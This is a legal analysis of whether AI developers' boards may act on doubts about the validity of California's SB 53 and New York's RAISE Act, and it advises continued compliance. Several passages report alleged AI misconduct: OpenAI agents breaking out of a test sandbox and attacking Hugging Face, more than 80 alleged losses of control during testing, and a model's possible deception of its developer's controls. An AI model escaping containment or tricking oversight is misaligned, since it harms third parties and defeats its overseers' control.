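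The best-known discussion of this problem is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Edgar v. MITE Corp* (1982). MITE wanted to buy an Illinois manufacturer, Chicago Rivet & Machine, and an Illinois law required it to register its offer with the state first. MITE won a preliminary injunction and published the offer three days later without registering. It later dropped the bid, but Illinois said it would seek penalties if the state won on appeal. The justices had to decide whether the case was moot.

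Justice Stevens thought there was, because the injunction gave MITE no permanent immunity. It barred one official from enforcing the law while the injunction was in effect. It did not cover other people whom the law allowed to sue, and it did not guarantee any protection afterward. Stevens also thought federal judges had no power to give such a guarantee, since nothing in the Constitution or any statute authorizes them to excuse people from a valid state law. He accepted that a state court might treat the injunction as a defense, but found no federal rule requiring it to.

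Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, thought that an injunction should protect the company permanently unless the order says otherwise. An order that only postpones the fine does little to reassure a company deciding whether to break a law it believes is invalid. Without lasting protection, companies would obey dubious laws instead of challenging them, and unconstitutional statutes would survive. Marshall also thought states would lose little, because they would give up penalties only against the company that had sued, only for the period of the order, and only where a judge had found serious doubt about the law.

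The majority did not choose between them. It struck down the Illinois law for burdening interstate commerce and left the effect of the injunction to a state court, if the issue ever came up there. The Supreme Court has not settled the question since. Mitchell sides with Stevens but adds that a company might still argue that it made an honest mistake of law, or that punishing it for relying on a court would violate due process.

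Stevens has the better argument about what an injunction is, but Marshall has the better one about fairness. Marshall's argument would be somewhat weaker for SB 53, whose penalties are civil, because most of the precedents he cited concerned criminal convictions. But SB 53 ties the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation, so a judge who thought the state could collect something might well decide that a company relying on a federal court order owed very little.

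### The older rule about penalties during a lawsuit

An older case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), is more favorable to companies and doesn't depend on how a judge worded an injunction. A state commission had declared an Oklahoma City laundry a monopoly and forbidden it to raise its prices without permission. When costs rose and the commission refused to lift the order, the company raised its prices anyway. It could be fined $500 for every day it disobeyed. Under Oklahoma law at the time, the company could get a court to review the order only by breaking it and appealing the fine.

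The Court held that the state could not make judicial review so dangerous. It temporarily halted the penalties and sent the case back for a decision on whether the prices were too low. Even if the company lost on that question, the Court said, the trial court should permanently bar the penalties that had built up during the suit, as long as the company had "reasonable ground" to contest the prices. The idea came from *Ex parte Young* (1908), a railroad case in which the Court objected to penalties so heavy that they frighten companies out of testing a law (Open Casebook, *Federal Court Review of State Activities*).

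A developer would quote the "reasonable ground" passage. It would have a decent argument about the risk summaries, since the Ninth Circuit has found a somewhat similar climate reporting requirement probably unconstitutional. Its argument about incident reports would be much weaker, because few courts have doubted that a state can ask for facts about past accidents.

California would answer that the laundry, unlike a developer, had no safe way to get into court. A developer can ask a federal judge to rule on SB 53 before breaking it, and the law's fines are unlikely to frighten a large developer. This is a strong answer, and *Love* probably helps a developer less than its wording suggests. *Love* does not help a company that stops complying without suing.

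Delay won't necessarily protect the company either. California generally has one year to sue for a statutory penalty, but that period pauses while an injunction or another statute prevents the suit. New York has a similar rule. In the example above, the attorney general could wait until the injunction ends and still sue in 2028 over the June release.

A developer that wants to rely on an injunction should therefore ask the judge to write into the order that the state may not later seek penalties for conduct while the injunction is in force. Stevens would have doubted the judge's power to agree, but explicit wording would at least prevent a dispute over what the order meant. The safer course is to prepare the summary anyway and keep it ready to publish. This takes some staff time but lets the company comply within days of a reversal.

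### The Corporate Transparency Act

Reversals can come quickly, as they did with the Corporate Transparency Act, a federal law that required millions of small American companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned them. Companies formed before 2024 had until January 1, 2025, to file. A willful violation could bring daily fines and up to two years in prison.

The first ruling against the law, in March 2024, hardly affected most companies. A federal judge in Alabama found the law unconstitutional but protected only the plaintiffs, who included a small-business association and its members. The Treasury told everyone else to keep filing. Then a Texas judge blocked the law nationwide, four weeks before the deadline.

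| Date | What happened | Deadline for companies formed before 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| December 3, 2024 | A Texas judge blocked the law nationwide | None |
| December 23, 2024 | A federal appeals panel lifted the block | January 13, 2025 |
| December 26, 2024 | Another panel of the same court restored it | None |
| January 23, 2025 | The Supreme Court lifted it again, but a second Texas order was still in effect | None |
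| February 18, 2025 | The judge in the second case suspended his own order | March 21, 2025 |
| March 21, 2025 | The Treasury exempted American companies by regulation | None for American companies |

A company that had done nothing in early December would have had three weeks' notice of the January 13 deadline, which was in effect for only three days. Companies with their paperwork ready could file or wait. In January, Justice Gorsuch wanted the Supreme Court to use the case to decide whether judges may issue universal injunctions. The Court took up that question a few months later in *CASA*.

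No court had to settle the disagreement between Stevens and Marshall here, because each time a court revived the law, the Treasury set a new deadline instead of penalizing companies for the days they had missed. A federal appeals court reversed the original Alabama ruling in December 2025, but by then the Treasury had already exempted the American companies that had relied on it. This is mildly reassuring for a developer, since it suggests that officials may not want to punish people for relying on a court ruling. It is weak evidence about California, though, because the Treasury was dealing with millions of small businesses and soon came under an administration that disliked the law, while California would be enforcing a law its own leaders support against a handful of large companies.

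The Treasury had set the deadline by regulation, and federal law lets courts postpone some federal regulations. *CASA* expressly left open whether judges can cancel a federal regulation for everyone. Neither power would help a developer subject to SB 53, because a state legislature set that law's duties and start date.

### Violations before and during a moratorium

Congress has already barred enforcement of its own marijuana laws without repealing them, an approach similar to the 2025 moratorium. Since late 2014, it has prohibited the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana programs. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let defendants who had followed state law use the ban to stop their prosecutions. But the court warned that marijuana was still illegal under federal law. Congress could restore the money at any time, and the government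 could then prosecute people for what they had done while the ban was in effect.

By the same reasoning, a developer that ignored SB 53 during an enforcement moratorium would be breaking a law that the state might enforce later. The comparison is imperfect because Congress was restricting its own prosecutors, while a moratorium would restrict the states. A company could argue that Congress meant to relieve developers of the burden altogether, and that a fine collected in year eleven for conduct in year two would defeat that purpose. A moratorium's sponsors could easily write in permanent protection for such conduct. If they only barred states from enforcing their laws "during" a period, California would have a good argument that it could penalize earlier violations once the period ended, and its rule pausing filing deadlines would help it bring old cases.

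A moratorium would probably also delay enforcement against earlier violations. If a developer violated its framework in 2026 and Congress imposed a moratorium in 2027, the state would probably have to wait to sue, because a lawsuit filed during the moratorium would be enforcement even though the violation came earlier. The three-year bar in the June 2026 House draft would have the same effect if it applied to existing laws without an exception for earlier violations.

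It is harder to say what would happen to past violations if Congress displaced the state duties for good, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act intend. Two Supreme Court cases point in opposite directions:

- *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill* (1964) involved Black protesters whom two southern states had convicted of trespassing for sitting at segregated lunch counters. While their appeals were pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gave people a right to be served. The Court threw out the convictions, although the protests had happened years before the Act.
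- *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) involved a worker who wanted damages under a law that Congress passed after her employer's misconduct. The Court refused, because it presumes that a new statute does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly says so.

A developer would point to the word "enforce" in section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, because a new suit over an old violation is enforcement. California would reply that *Hamm* concerned conduct that Congress had turned into a right. The FRONTIER Act would make most of the same conduct a federal violation, so there is much less reason to think Congress wanted to forgive it. The developer's reading fits the text a little better, but a judge could reasonably accept either reading. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence that preserves penalties for earlier violations.

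### Is an unenforceable law still positive law?

Delaware's definition of bad faith refers to positive law, and only law that binds the company counts. A statute that Congress has fully displaced no longer counts because it binds no one. A statute under an injunction is harder to classify. On Mitchell's view it is still law, because the legislature enacted it and has not repealed it, but whether it validly binds the company is uncertain until the litigation ends.

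A statute would arguably still be law during an enforcement moratorium. The best argument against this is that a duty with no penalty behind it is only advice, and the 19th-century philosopher John Austin defined law roughly as a command backed by a threat. But modern statutes contain many duties without a matching penalty. SB 53, for example, gives smaller frontier developers duties but reserves its civil penalties for large ones, and it would be odd to say that the smaller developers' duties are not law. A moratorium would put large developers in much the same position for a few years.

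SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. A company could argue that an enforcement moratorium preempts the whole statute, so the duties lapse under California's own law along with the penalties. The words "to the extent" count against this argument. If Congress forbids only enforcement, the natural reading is that the penalty section stops applying and the duty to follow a framework remains. An injunction based on the First Amendment would not trigger the clause, because it would not involve preemption. The RAISE Act has no such clause, so a company could not make this argument in New York.

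No Delaware court appears to have decided whether a statute in either condition counts as positive law. A board that wants to avoid being the test case should treat such a statute as law until Congress displaces the duty itself or the courts finally hold the statute invalid.

### Federal standards and contracts that can replace state duties

California's SB 53 also has two exceptions that could relieve a company of a duty without a new act of Congress or a ruling against the state. One lets a company follow a designated federal standard for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a law, a regulation or even a guidance document, but the standard must be strict enough and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A general federal rule about reporting cyberattacks would probably not meet the requirement about intent.

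A developer that wants to use a designated federal standard must first tell the office. After that, following the standard is enough, even if the developer sends no report to California. Failing to meet the standard violates SB 53, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a developer that opts in. The developer can later opt out, and the office must withdraw a designation if the standard stops qualifying. The option does not cover the framework, the transparency reports or the ban on misleading statements.

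There is no sign that the office has designated a federal standard, and it has no obvious one to choose. The FRONTIER Act might supply one, since its usual deadline is stricter than California's. If Congress passed the Act without making clear whether it displaced SB 53, a designation would spare developers from reporting the same incident twice while the courts decided.

The other exception gives the executive branch some power over SB 53. The act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. If a defense contract forbade a developer to reveal anything about a particular model, including whether it had caused an incident, the developer would not have to report the incident to California. An agency could therefore suspend part of the statute for one company by contract, which an executive order cannot do.

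The exception is narrow. The word "strictly" suggests that the company must be unable to obey both the contract and SB 53. The statute already lets developers redact published documents to protect national security, which may avoid some conflicts. A contract about one model would not excuse the company from having a framework for its other models. Before relying on the exception, a board would need a lawyer to identify the contract term and the specific duty it conflicts with.

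## Whether directors may act on their doubts about a law's validity

Directors who think SB 53 is invalid may have the company challenge it in court, lobby Congress to displace it, or argue that it does not cover a particular situation. The company should keep complying in the meantime. Delaware law clearly forbids directors to break a law for profit when they know it binds the company. The law is less clear about directors who sincerely believed the law they broke was invalid, and no Delaware court appears to have decided such a case. An honest disagreement about what a law means protects directors much better than a belief that the law is invalid.

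### Why profit is no excuse

Delaware law does not let directors break a law because doing so is more profitable than complying. Suppose a large developer's new model is ready but its transparency report isn't, and waiting three weeks for the report would cost $60 million in sales. California can collect at most $1 million if the developer releases the model without the report, but the board may not use that difference to justify the release.

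Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company may exist only for "lawful business or purposes", so its directors have no authority to break the law on its behalf. A textbook in H2O, a library of free law casebooks, explains that illegal acts are outside a company's powers. Under section 102(b)(7), the charter clauses that protect careless directors cannot cover "a knowing violation of law". *Corporate Disobedience* (Pollman, 2018) points out that courts do not defer to a decision to break the law as they do to ordinary business decisions. The statute does not limit "law" to Delaware's own, so California's and New York's laws count too.

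*Disney* treats an intent to violate positive law as bad faith. Two years earlier, in *Metro Communication v. Advanced Mobilecomm Technologies* (2004), the Court of Chancery wrote that a fiduciary may not run a business illegally "even if the fiduciary believes that the illegal activity will result in profits".

*Massey* (2011) arose after an explosion in one of Massey Energy's coal mines killed 29 workers. Stockholders accused the directors and officers of knowingly breaking safety laws to produce more coal. The chief executive had said openly that he understood mine safety better than the regulators did. Leo Strine, then a Vice Chancellor, thought the stockholders' claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss. He wrote that directors who dislike a law "can lobby to get it changed", but that until it changes they must try in good faith to make the company comply.

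The American Law Institute (ALI), a body of judges, lawyers and professors whose work courts often follow, reached the same position in its *Principles of Corporate Governance* (1994). Section 2.01 requires a company to obey the law to the same extent as a person must, even when doing so reduces profit. According to the comments, a company usually may not choose to break the law and accept the liability, because the legislature has already weighed the costs and benefits of the conduct and the company should not redo the calculation in its own favor. Breach of contract is the main exception, because the law often accepts damages as a substitute for performance. The ALI's newer Restatement on corporate governance keeps the limit, defining a company's objective as increasing its economic value "within the boundaries of the law".

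The structure of the state laws suggests that their penalties are not a price for noncompliance, though a developer might argue that SB 53's are so small that California must have meant them as one. New York triples its maximum penalty after the first violation, which would be unusual if the penalty were a price.

### Whether a sincere belief that a law is invalid is a defense

A director might answer that he broke no law because an unconstitutional statute does not bind anyone. This defense is strong if the courts later find the statute unconstitutional. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a civil rights leader who had marched without a permit, holding that a person may ignore a law that unconstitutionally requires a license to speak. A developer that refused to publish a risk summary and later won on First Amendment grounds could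 similarly argue that it had never owed California the summary.

A director whose company loses needs a second argument, that he did not *know* he was breaking the law. The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *City of Birmingham Retirement and Relief System v. Good* (2017), a case about the power company Duke Energy, gives him some support. Under that decision, directors protected by a charter clause are liable only if they knew, or had facts showing, that their conduct was "legally improper". A director who honestly thinks a statute is void does not think it improper to disregard it, and if he is wrong about the constitutional law, that mistake isn't bad faith.

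The best precedent against this argument is a tax case, *Cheek v. United States* (1991). An airline pilot who had stopped filing tax returns was charged with crimes that required a "willful" violation. The US Supreme Court held that his belief that wages were not income under the tax code could be a defense, even if it was unreasonable, because someone who misreads the code does not know what it requires. His belief that the income tax was unconstitutional was no defense, because it showed that he knew what the code required and had decided that it was invalid. The Court added that he could have paid the tax and sued for a refund.

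*Cheek*'s reasoning carries over well, although the case does not bind a Delaware court and "willful" in a criminal tax statute is not the same as bad faith in corporate law. A director who votes to ignore SB 53 because he thinks it unconstitutional has read the law, understands what it requires and knows that the company is not complying. He also has a safe alternative, since the company can sue to challenge the law. If his opinion were enough, any board with a constitutional theory could exempt its company from any statute, and *Massey*'s requirement to comply until the law changes would have very little effect.

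Doubting that a law is valid is also different from believing that it is invalid. A director who thinks a court is about as likely as not to block the requirement to provide risk summaries also thinks there is about an even chance that the company must provide them. If he votes to withhold them, he is knowingly taking that chance of breaking the law, and it would be hard to say he sincerely believes the law is invalid. The constitutional objections to incident reports and the duty to follow a framework are much weaker, so he could hardly claim even that much doubt about those requirements.

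The arguments against the defense are stronger overall. A director with a firm, well-advised view about the risk summaries might still persuade a judge that he did not act in bad faith, particularly if the company had been open about what it was doing.

Pollman (2019) is skeptical that fiduciary law can police this kind of conduct. Her examples of companies that push or cross legal limits include Uber and marijuana businesses that are legal only under state law. Stockholders who buy shares in a marijuana company are unlikely to sue its directors for selling marijuana. Investors in an AI developer may likewise be happy for it to skip a safety filing, until the company suffers a large loss and a plaintiff can use the omission in a lawsuit. This is a good reason to doubt that directors will often be sued, but the violation is still unlawful, and Pollman concludes that companies should seek legal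 change through lawful democratic processes.

### Doubt about what a law means

Directors are much safer when the company accepts that a law is valid and disagrees with the government about what the law requires. The leading recent example is TransUnion, a credit reporting company. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that TransUnion had misled customers about its credit scores and had signed people up for paid subscriptions after "free" or one-dollar offers. In January 2017 the company accepted a consent order. It paid a $3 million penalty, set aside $13.9 million for customers and agreed to change its advertising.

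The two sides then disagreed about the details. The order required a notice that lenders were "not likely" to use the same score, but TransUnion wrote that they "may not". The heading above the notice had to be twice the size of the text, or 24 points, but TransUnion used 19.63 points so that it would fit on one line. The company also thought that the requirement for a check box did not apply to advertising on other companies' websites.

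A larger dispute was over when TransUnion had to carry out its compliance plan. The company had to submit the plan and carry it out after the CFPB said it had no objection, but the CFPB never replied. TransUnion's outside lawyer, who had worked in the CFPB's enforcement office, advised that the company could wait, and the general counsel passed this advice to the board at least five times. In May 2019 the CFPB said the company should not have waited. The CFPB sued in 2022, and a federal judge rejected TransUnion's argument that the order was unenforceable without the CFPB's approval.

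In *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation* (2024), stockholders argued that the directors had knowingly let the company break the law for profit, as in *Massey*. Vice Chancellor Will dismissed the case. She accepted that the board knew what the CFPB thought and that the company might have profited from the disputed practices. But the board had received regular reports, and management had fixed most of the problems and kept trying to settle the rest. "Imperfect compliance is not bad faith," she wrote. Her decision did not depend on which side was right about the order.

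The opinion separates this kind of dispute from deliberate lawbreaking, which involves "meaningful—not trifling or technical—violations" of laws integral to the business. A court would probably view the omission of one minor item from a transparency report the same way as TransUnion's font size. It would be less forgiving if a company decided that its framework did not apply to its most dangerous model.

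*TransUnion* offers little help to a board that ignores a law it considers invalid. The company never claimed the order was void, and its directors could cite years of effort to comply with it.

### OpenAI's disputed framework

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a dispute arose over what the law required of OpenAI. In early February 2026, the company released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating triggered safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The group said OpenAI had therefore violated SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

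*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company reads it as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It had said so in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though the company accepted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

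Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said he did not find the framework ambiguous. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should at least have clarified the text before the release. It also noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI's directors could cite *TransUnion* if stockholders sued over the release, because OpenAI had an interpretation, tested the model against it and published its reasoning. But OpenAI is in a weaker position than TransUnion in one respect. It wrote the disputed document itself, and it is harder to sympathize with a company that benefits from leaving its own rule unclear. TransUnion was bound by terms it had negotiated with a regulator, whereas OpenAI could have rewritten the sentence and published its reasons within 30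 days.

The argument also weakens each time the same problem recurs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that an unreleased model involved appeared to meet the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold, "critical", which calls for safeguards before development continues. By then the company had known for five months that outsiders read its framework differently. A board in that position should ask management for a written interpretation of every threshold and have the framework amended where its text does not match that interpretation.

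The Hugging Face attack raised a similar question about incident reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the episode, partly because it happened during a safety evaluation. That reading is plausible, but the statute exempts a model's deception of its developer only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed this one to measure how well its models could hack. California could argue that the exemption therefore doesn't cover tricking the company's own controls, although it would also have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

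A developer unsure whether it must report can report anyway. The report takes some staff time and is exempt from public-records requests, while not reporting risks a penalty and a dispute about the developer's motive. In the California Department of Justice's *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. With that many alleged episodes, a general policy on what to report matters more than the answer in any single case.

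The caption of that complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, so the case may not settle what SB 53 means. In the complaint, the state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If that is true, it would hurt directors who wanted to rely on *TransUnion*, where the company's cooperation with its regulator was one of the main reasons the directors won. When the state subpoenaed OpenAI in September, it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

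### Four ways to respond to a doubtful law

A board that doubts a law's validity has four options. The table compares them, assuming that a court eventually rules on the law and that no injunction protects the company in the meantime.

| Course | If the court upholds the law | If the court holds it invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | No violation | The company did work it did not owe |
| Comply and sue | No violation, but the company has paid for a lawsuit | The company is free of the duty |
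| Openly refuse | Penalties, and directors must defend a deliberate violation | Probably no violation |
| Quietly neglect | Penalties, and the secrecy suggests bad faith | Probably no violation of that duty, but false claims of compliance may still break other laws |

Complying without suing is the safest course and often the best. A lawsuit is expensive, annoys a regulator the company will deal with for years, and may set a bad precedent. Directors have no general duty to challenge every law they think is invalid, and they can treat the decision whether to sue as an ordinary business judgment.

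A company that doubts a law's validity can act on that doubt without breaking the law, by complying and suing. Before Congress passed the Declaratory Judgment Act in 1934, a company often had to violate a law to get a ruling on it. Now a federal court can rule before anyone violates the law. In *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), police had threatened to arrest a man for handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War, and the US Supreme Court held that he could challenge the law without first being arrested.

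xAI chose to sue over California's training-data law. It filed three days before the law took effect and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The phrase also shows the main drawback of complying first, since a company can't take back a secret it has published. A developer that faces this problem should ask for an injunction early enough for the judge to rule before the deadline. SB 53 reduces the difficulty by letting developers redact trade secrets.

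Ripken (2024), in *Corporate Civil Disobedience*, defends open refusal, arguing that a company's conscientious breach of a bad law can contribute to democratic debate, though it has drawbacks and risks. The American Bar Association also recognizes, in its model rules for lawyers, that testing a law may sometimes require disobeying it. The rules forbid lawyers to help with a crime or fraud, but let them help a client make a good-faith effort to determine whether a law is valid.

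Arguments for civil disobedience work best for someone with no other way to be heard. A frontier developer has lobbyists, access to the press and the money to sue. Civil disobedience also usually involves accepting the punishment personally, whereas a board that refused to obey SB 53 would accept it on behalf of stockholders. Some AI developers, including OpenAI's operating company, are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit but still may not break the law for a good cause.

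If a board openly refuses to comply anyway, it should refuse only the duty it thinks invalid and keep complying with the rest. It should first get a written legal opinion, tell the attorney general what the company is withholding and why, and be ready to comply as soon as it loses. Telling the attorney general would be good evidence of an honest motive but even stronger evidence that the violation was deliberate, so a judge who followed *Cheek* might hold the directors liable based on that disclosure. Open refusal makes sense only if a court has refused to hear the company's challenge before it violates the law, which is roughly the Oklahoma laundry's position before *Love*.

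Quietly ignoring the law is the worst choice. It doesn't test the law's validity, because it produces no ruling. When somebody discovers the violation, a claim that the directors thought the law was unconstitutional will look like something their lawyers came up with afterward. Ignoring the law also tends to create a second violation. SB 53 forbids a company from misleading people about its compliance, so one that stopped running the security checks in its framework would have to admit it publicly or risk breaking that rule too.

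### Lobbying while complying

A company can comply with a law while campaigning against it. *Massey* expressly allows this, and the Duke Energy case suggests that directors have considerable discretion.

In 2013, environmental groups gave notice that they would sue three Duke subsidiaries over pollution from coal ash ponds in North Carolina. Under the federal Clean Water Act, a regulator can block such a suit by bringing its own within 60 days. North Carolina's regulator did so and then negotiated a settlement with a $99,000 fine and a compliance schedule. In February 2014, before the settlement was final, a pipe burst under another pond and released 27 million gallons of coal ash slurry and wastewater into the Dan River. Duke had never inspected the pipe, although a station manager had recommended a $20,000 camera inspection in both 2011 and 2012. The subsidiaries pleaded guilty to nine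 misdemeanors and paid $102 million in fines.

Stockholders alleged that the directors had let Duke collude with the regulator to escape its obligations, partly by asking the regulator to sue before the environmental groups could. The Delaware Supreme Court found no specific evidence of such a request, and added that making one would have been a reasonable business decision and "neither illegal nor improper". The court dismissed the case 4-1 because the board had received reports about the ponds and the facts did not suggest bad faith.

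If a company may ask its regulator for a more convenient lawsuit, it may surely ask Congress for a different law. The First Amendment protects a developer's right to ask elected officials to change its duties, including by lobbying for section 9 of the FRONTIER Act. The developer can even argue that SB 53 is unconstitutional while sending California its quarterly risk summaries, because it isn't dishonest to obey a law while trying to get rid of it.

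Chief Justice Strine, who had earlier decided *Massey*, dissented. He thought the stockholders had described a board that supported a strategy of breaking environmental laws and using political influence to limit the consequences. The majority read the facts differently, but it did not approve of such a strategy. Directors should therefore keep lobbying separate from compliance. It would be very damaging if a board's minutes showed that it had cut its SB 53 compliance budget because its lobbyists expected a federal bill to pass.

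A developer might be tempted to use SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts by asking an agency for a secrecy clause that excuses it from reporting incidents. Under the majority's reasoning, asking is probably not improper. But if the clause's only purpose were to avoid the state law, asking for it would closely resemble the conduct Strine described, and California would have good reason to challenge the clause.

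### What law firms have advised and when directors can rely on it

After President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, prominent law firms told their clients to keep complying with state AI laws. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), published four days after the order, gave this advice under the heading "Stay the Course". The firm had looked for federal laws that might preempt the most significant state AI laws and thought none was likely to. It expected courts to refuse the Justice Department injunctions unless the administration developed a more specific legal argument. But it warned that the FTC might cause trouble for companies that appeared to have changed their models' behavior to satisfy a state.

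White & Case's *State AI laws under federal scrutiny* named SB 53 among the laws the order would probably not affect in the short term. It called continued compliance "the most prudent approach" until "there is greater clarity". The advice is sound, but a board should not treat greater clarity alone as a reason to stop complying. A committee vote on the FRONTIER Act or a federal lawsuit against California, for example, could make a law's future clearer without ending anyone's duties under it.

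Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about self-improving AI systems, advises general counsel to present the safety of these systems to the board as a compliance obligation rather than a business risk. Doing so should improve oversight. It also makes it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know a legal duty was involved, which is probably why some executives would prefer to call it a business risk.

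Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on an expert, such as a lawyer, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence. In *TransUnion*, the directors kept this protection even though the federal judge rejected the lawyer's interpretation. Will explained that whether the advice was correct was "beside the point" because nothing suggested that the directors had followed it in bad faith.

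A law firm's public newsletter probably does not qualify, because the company did not hire the firm to answer its question. White & Case's alert carries a notice that readers should not treat it as legal advice. The newsletters still matter as evidence. If one lawyer told a board that it could ignore SB 53 because of the executive order, a plaintiff would ask why the directors believed that lawyer when large firms had publicly advised the opposite. Directors who hire lawyers until one gives the desired answer have not chosen an expert with reasonable care.

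The advice must also cover the action the board takes. A lawyer who concludes that SB 53's requirement to publish risk summaries is probably unconstitutional has not advised the directors that the company may stop publishing them. The directors should ask separately how likely the company is to win, what it risks by not complying in the meantime and whether it can sue first. A lawyer who answers all three questions will usually recommend complying and suing, and a director who then votes to withhold the summaries is not relying on that advice.

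Good legal advice about what a law means protects directors more than good advice about whether it is valid. If a lawyer tells the board that a framework's safeguards do not apply to a certain model, the directors can reasonably believe that the company is obeying the law. But directors who are told that the law is probably void still know that the company is not doing what the law requires. Section 141(e) might help them show good faith, but a lawyer cannot authorize the company to violate the law.

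A company that cites its lawyer's opinion as a defense may have to hand over the opinion and related messages. In one of its demands to TransUnion, the CFPB asked about the legal advice the company had followed. Section 141(e) also protects only directors. The CFPB sued the president of a TransUnion subsidiary personally, so executives who run an AI developer's compliance program have their own reasons to want the advice in writing.

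## How uncertainty affects each element of an oversight claim

No court appears to have ruled on whether a violation of SB 53 or the RAISE Act can support an oversight claim, let alone on how the threat of preemption would affect one. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, which analyzes the connection between SB 53 and the Caremark duty in detail, noted in March 2026 that nobody had brought such a case. The best guide is how Delaware judges have treated other laws. Their decisions suggest that the threat of preemption gives directors more freedom over how to monitor compliance, and that it may reduce the damages if a court later finds the law invalid. They also suggest that it doesn't excuse directors from monitoring or let them ignore a warning.

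### Whether there is a law to oversee, and whether it matters enough

A stockholder must first point to a law that bound the company at the time. SB 53 meets this requirement today, whatever Congress is considering.

The law must also be important to the company. In *TransUnion*, the Delaware Court of Chancery described oversight liability as an utter failure to oversee compliance with the "material laws" that constrain the business. The food safety rules in *Marchand* mattered because the company sold ice cream and unsafe ice cream could kill people, not because of the size of the fines. SB 53 is material for the same reason, since it addresses catastrophic harm from a developer's main product. This is true even though its fines are small, and even if Congress overrides it within a year.

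Stanford Law School accepts that no court has called AI safety "mission critical" and that Delaware judges have not automatically extended the idea to software. It argues that SB 53 helps the plaintiff most against a company with many products, which might otherwise dismiss one model's failure as a local loss. The statute requires a framework no matter how many other products the company sells. Preemption would leave model safety just as central to the business, but it would remove the law the plaintiff relies on, and *SolarWinds* suggests that showing a central risk is rarely enough without such a law.

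Some SB 53 duties are also more central than others. A late summary of internal-use risks is closer to the font-size issue in TransUnion than to a mine explosion. Failing to secure model weights as the company committed to do in its framework is much more serious. The duty to follow the framework is therefore the most useful one for stockholders, and it is also among the least exposed to a First Amendment challenge.

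### How much monitoring the board must do

Uncertainty gives directors the most discretion in choosing a monitoring system. Stanford Law School notes that courts generally defer to a board's choice if some reasonable system exists. A board may therefore consider how long a law is likely to last when it decides how much to invest in monitoring.

Suppose management offers the board two ways to track SB 53 compliance: custom software that costs $5 million and pays for itself in five years, or a small team that checks each duty by hand for $1 million a year. The board would be making an ordinary business decision if it chose the team because Congress may replace the law in 2027, but not if it rejected both options.

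A cheaper oversight system still has to work. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the audit committee of Kandi Technologies, which makes electric vehicle parts, had failed to follow up on years of auditors' warnings about deals with related parties. The judge did not accept the committee's mere existence as a defense. An AI developer's risk committee would be in similar trouble if it discussed "AI regulation" once a year and never asked whether the company had sent California its reports.

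Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) argues that fragmented AI regulation leaves directors without a baseline of compliance that would let them feel safe. In other areas, rules on audit committees and codes of ethics provide such a baseline. Akin was writing about companies that use AI in general, and its point applies less to large frontier developers, because SB 53 gives them a fairly definite list of duties. But where the rules are unclear, a cautious board would monitor more closely.

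### Red flags and bad faith

News that Congress may override SB 53 isn't a red flag, because it isn't evidence that the company is breaking the law. It also doesn't make a real warning less serious. If a safety engineer reports that the company skipped a test its framework promised, the directors must deal with the report even while Congress is considering preemption.

Directors have considerable latitude in how they respond to a warning. TransUnion's board learned of three investigative demands and four formal notices that the regulator might sue. The stockholders' claim still failed because management had set up a compliance committee, revised its plan and replaced the outside lawyer whose interpretation the regulator had rejected. The opinion also cites the Marriott data breach case, in which the directors won although the company's repair plan was "probably too slow".

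*Teamsters v. Chou* (2020) had the opposite result. A subsidiary of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen had illegally repackaged cancer drugs, and the board had ignored years of warnings, including a Justice Department subpoena. Criminal and civil penalties came to $885 million. The judge found that the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

An ongoing legal dispute can make a red flag weaker evidence against a board. The *TransUnion* opinion relies on earlier decisions that a "hotly disputed" lawsuit over an alleged violation does not show that the board knowingly allowed one. But the companies in those decisions were disputing whether they had broken the law. The decisions would be much less helpful to a developer that admits it stopped filing and argues that the statute is unconstitutional.

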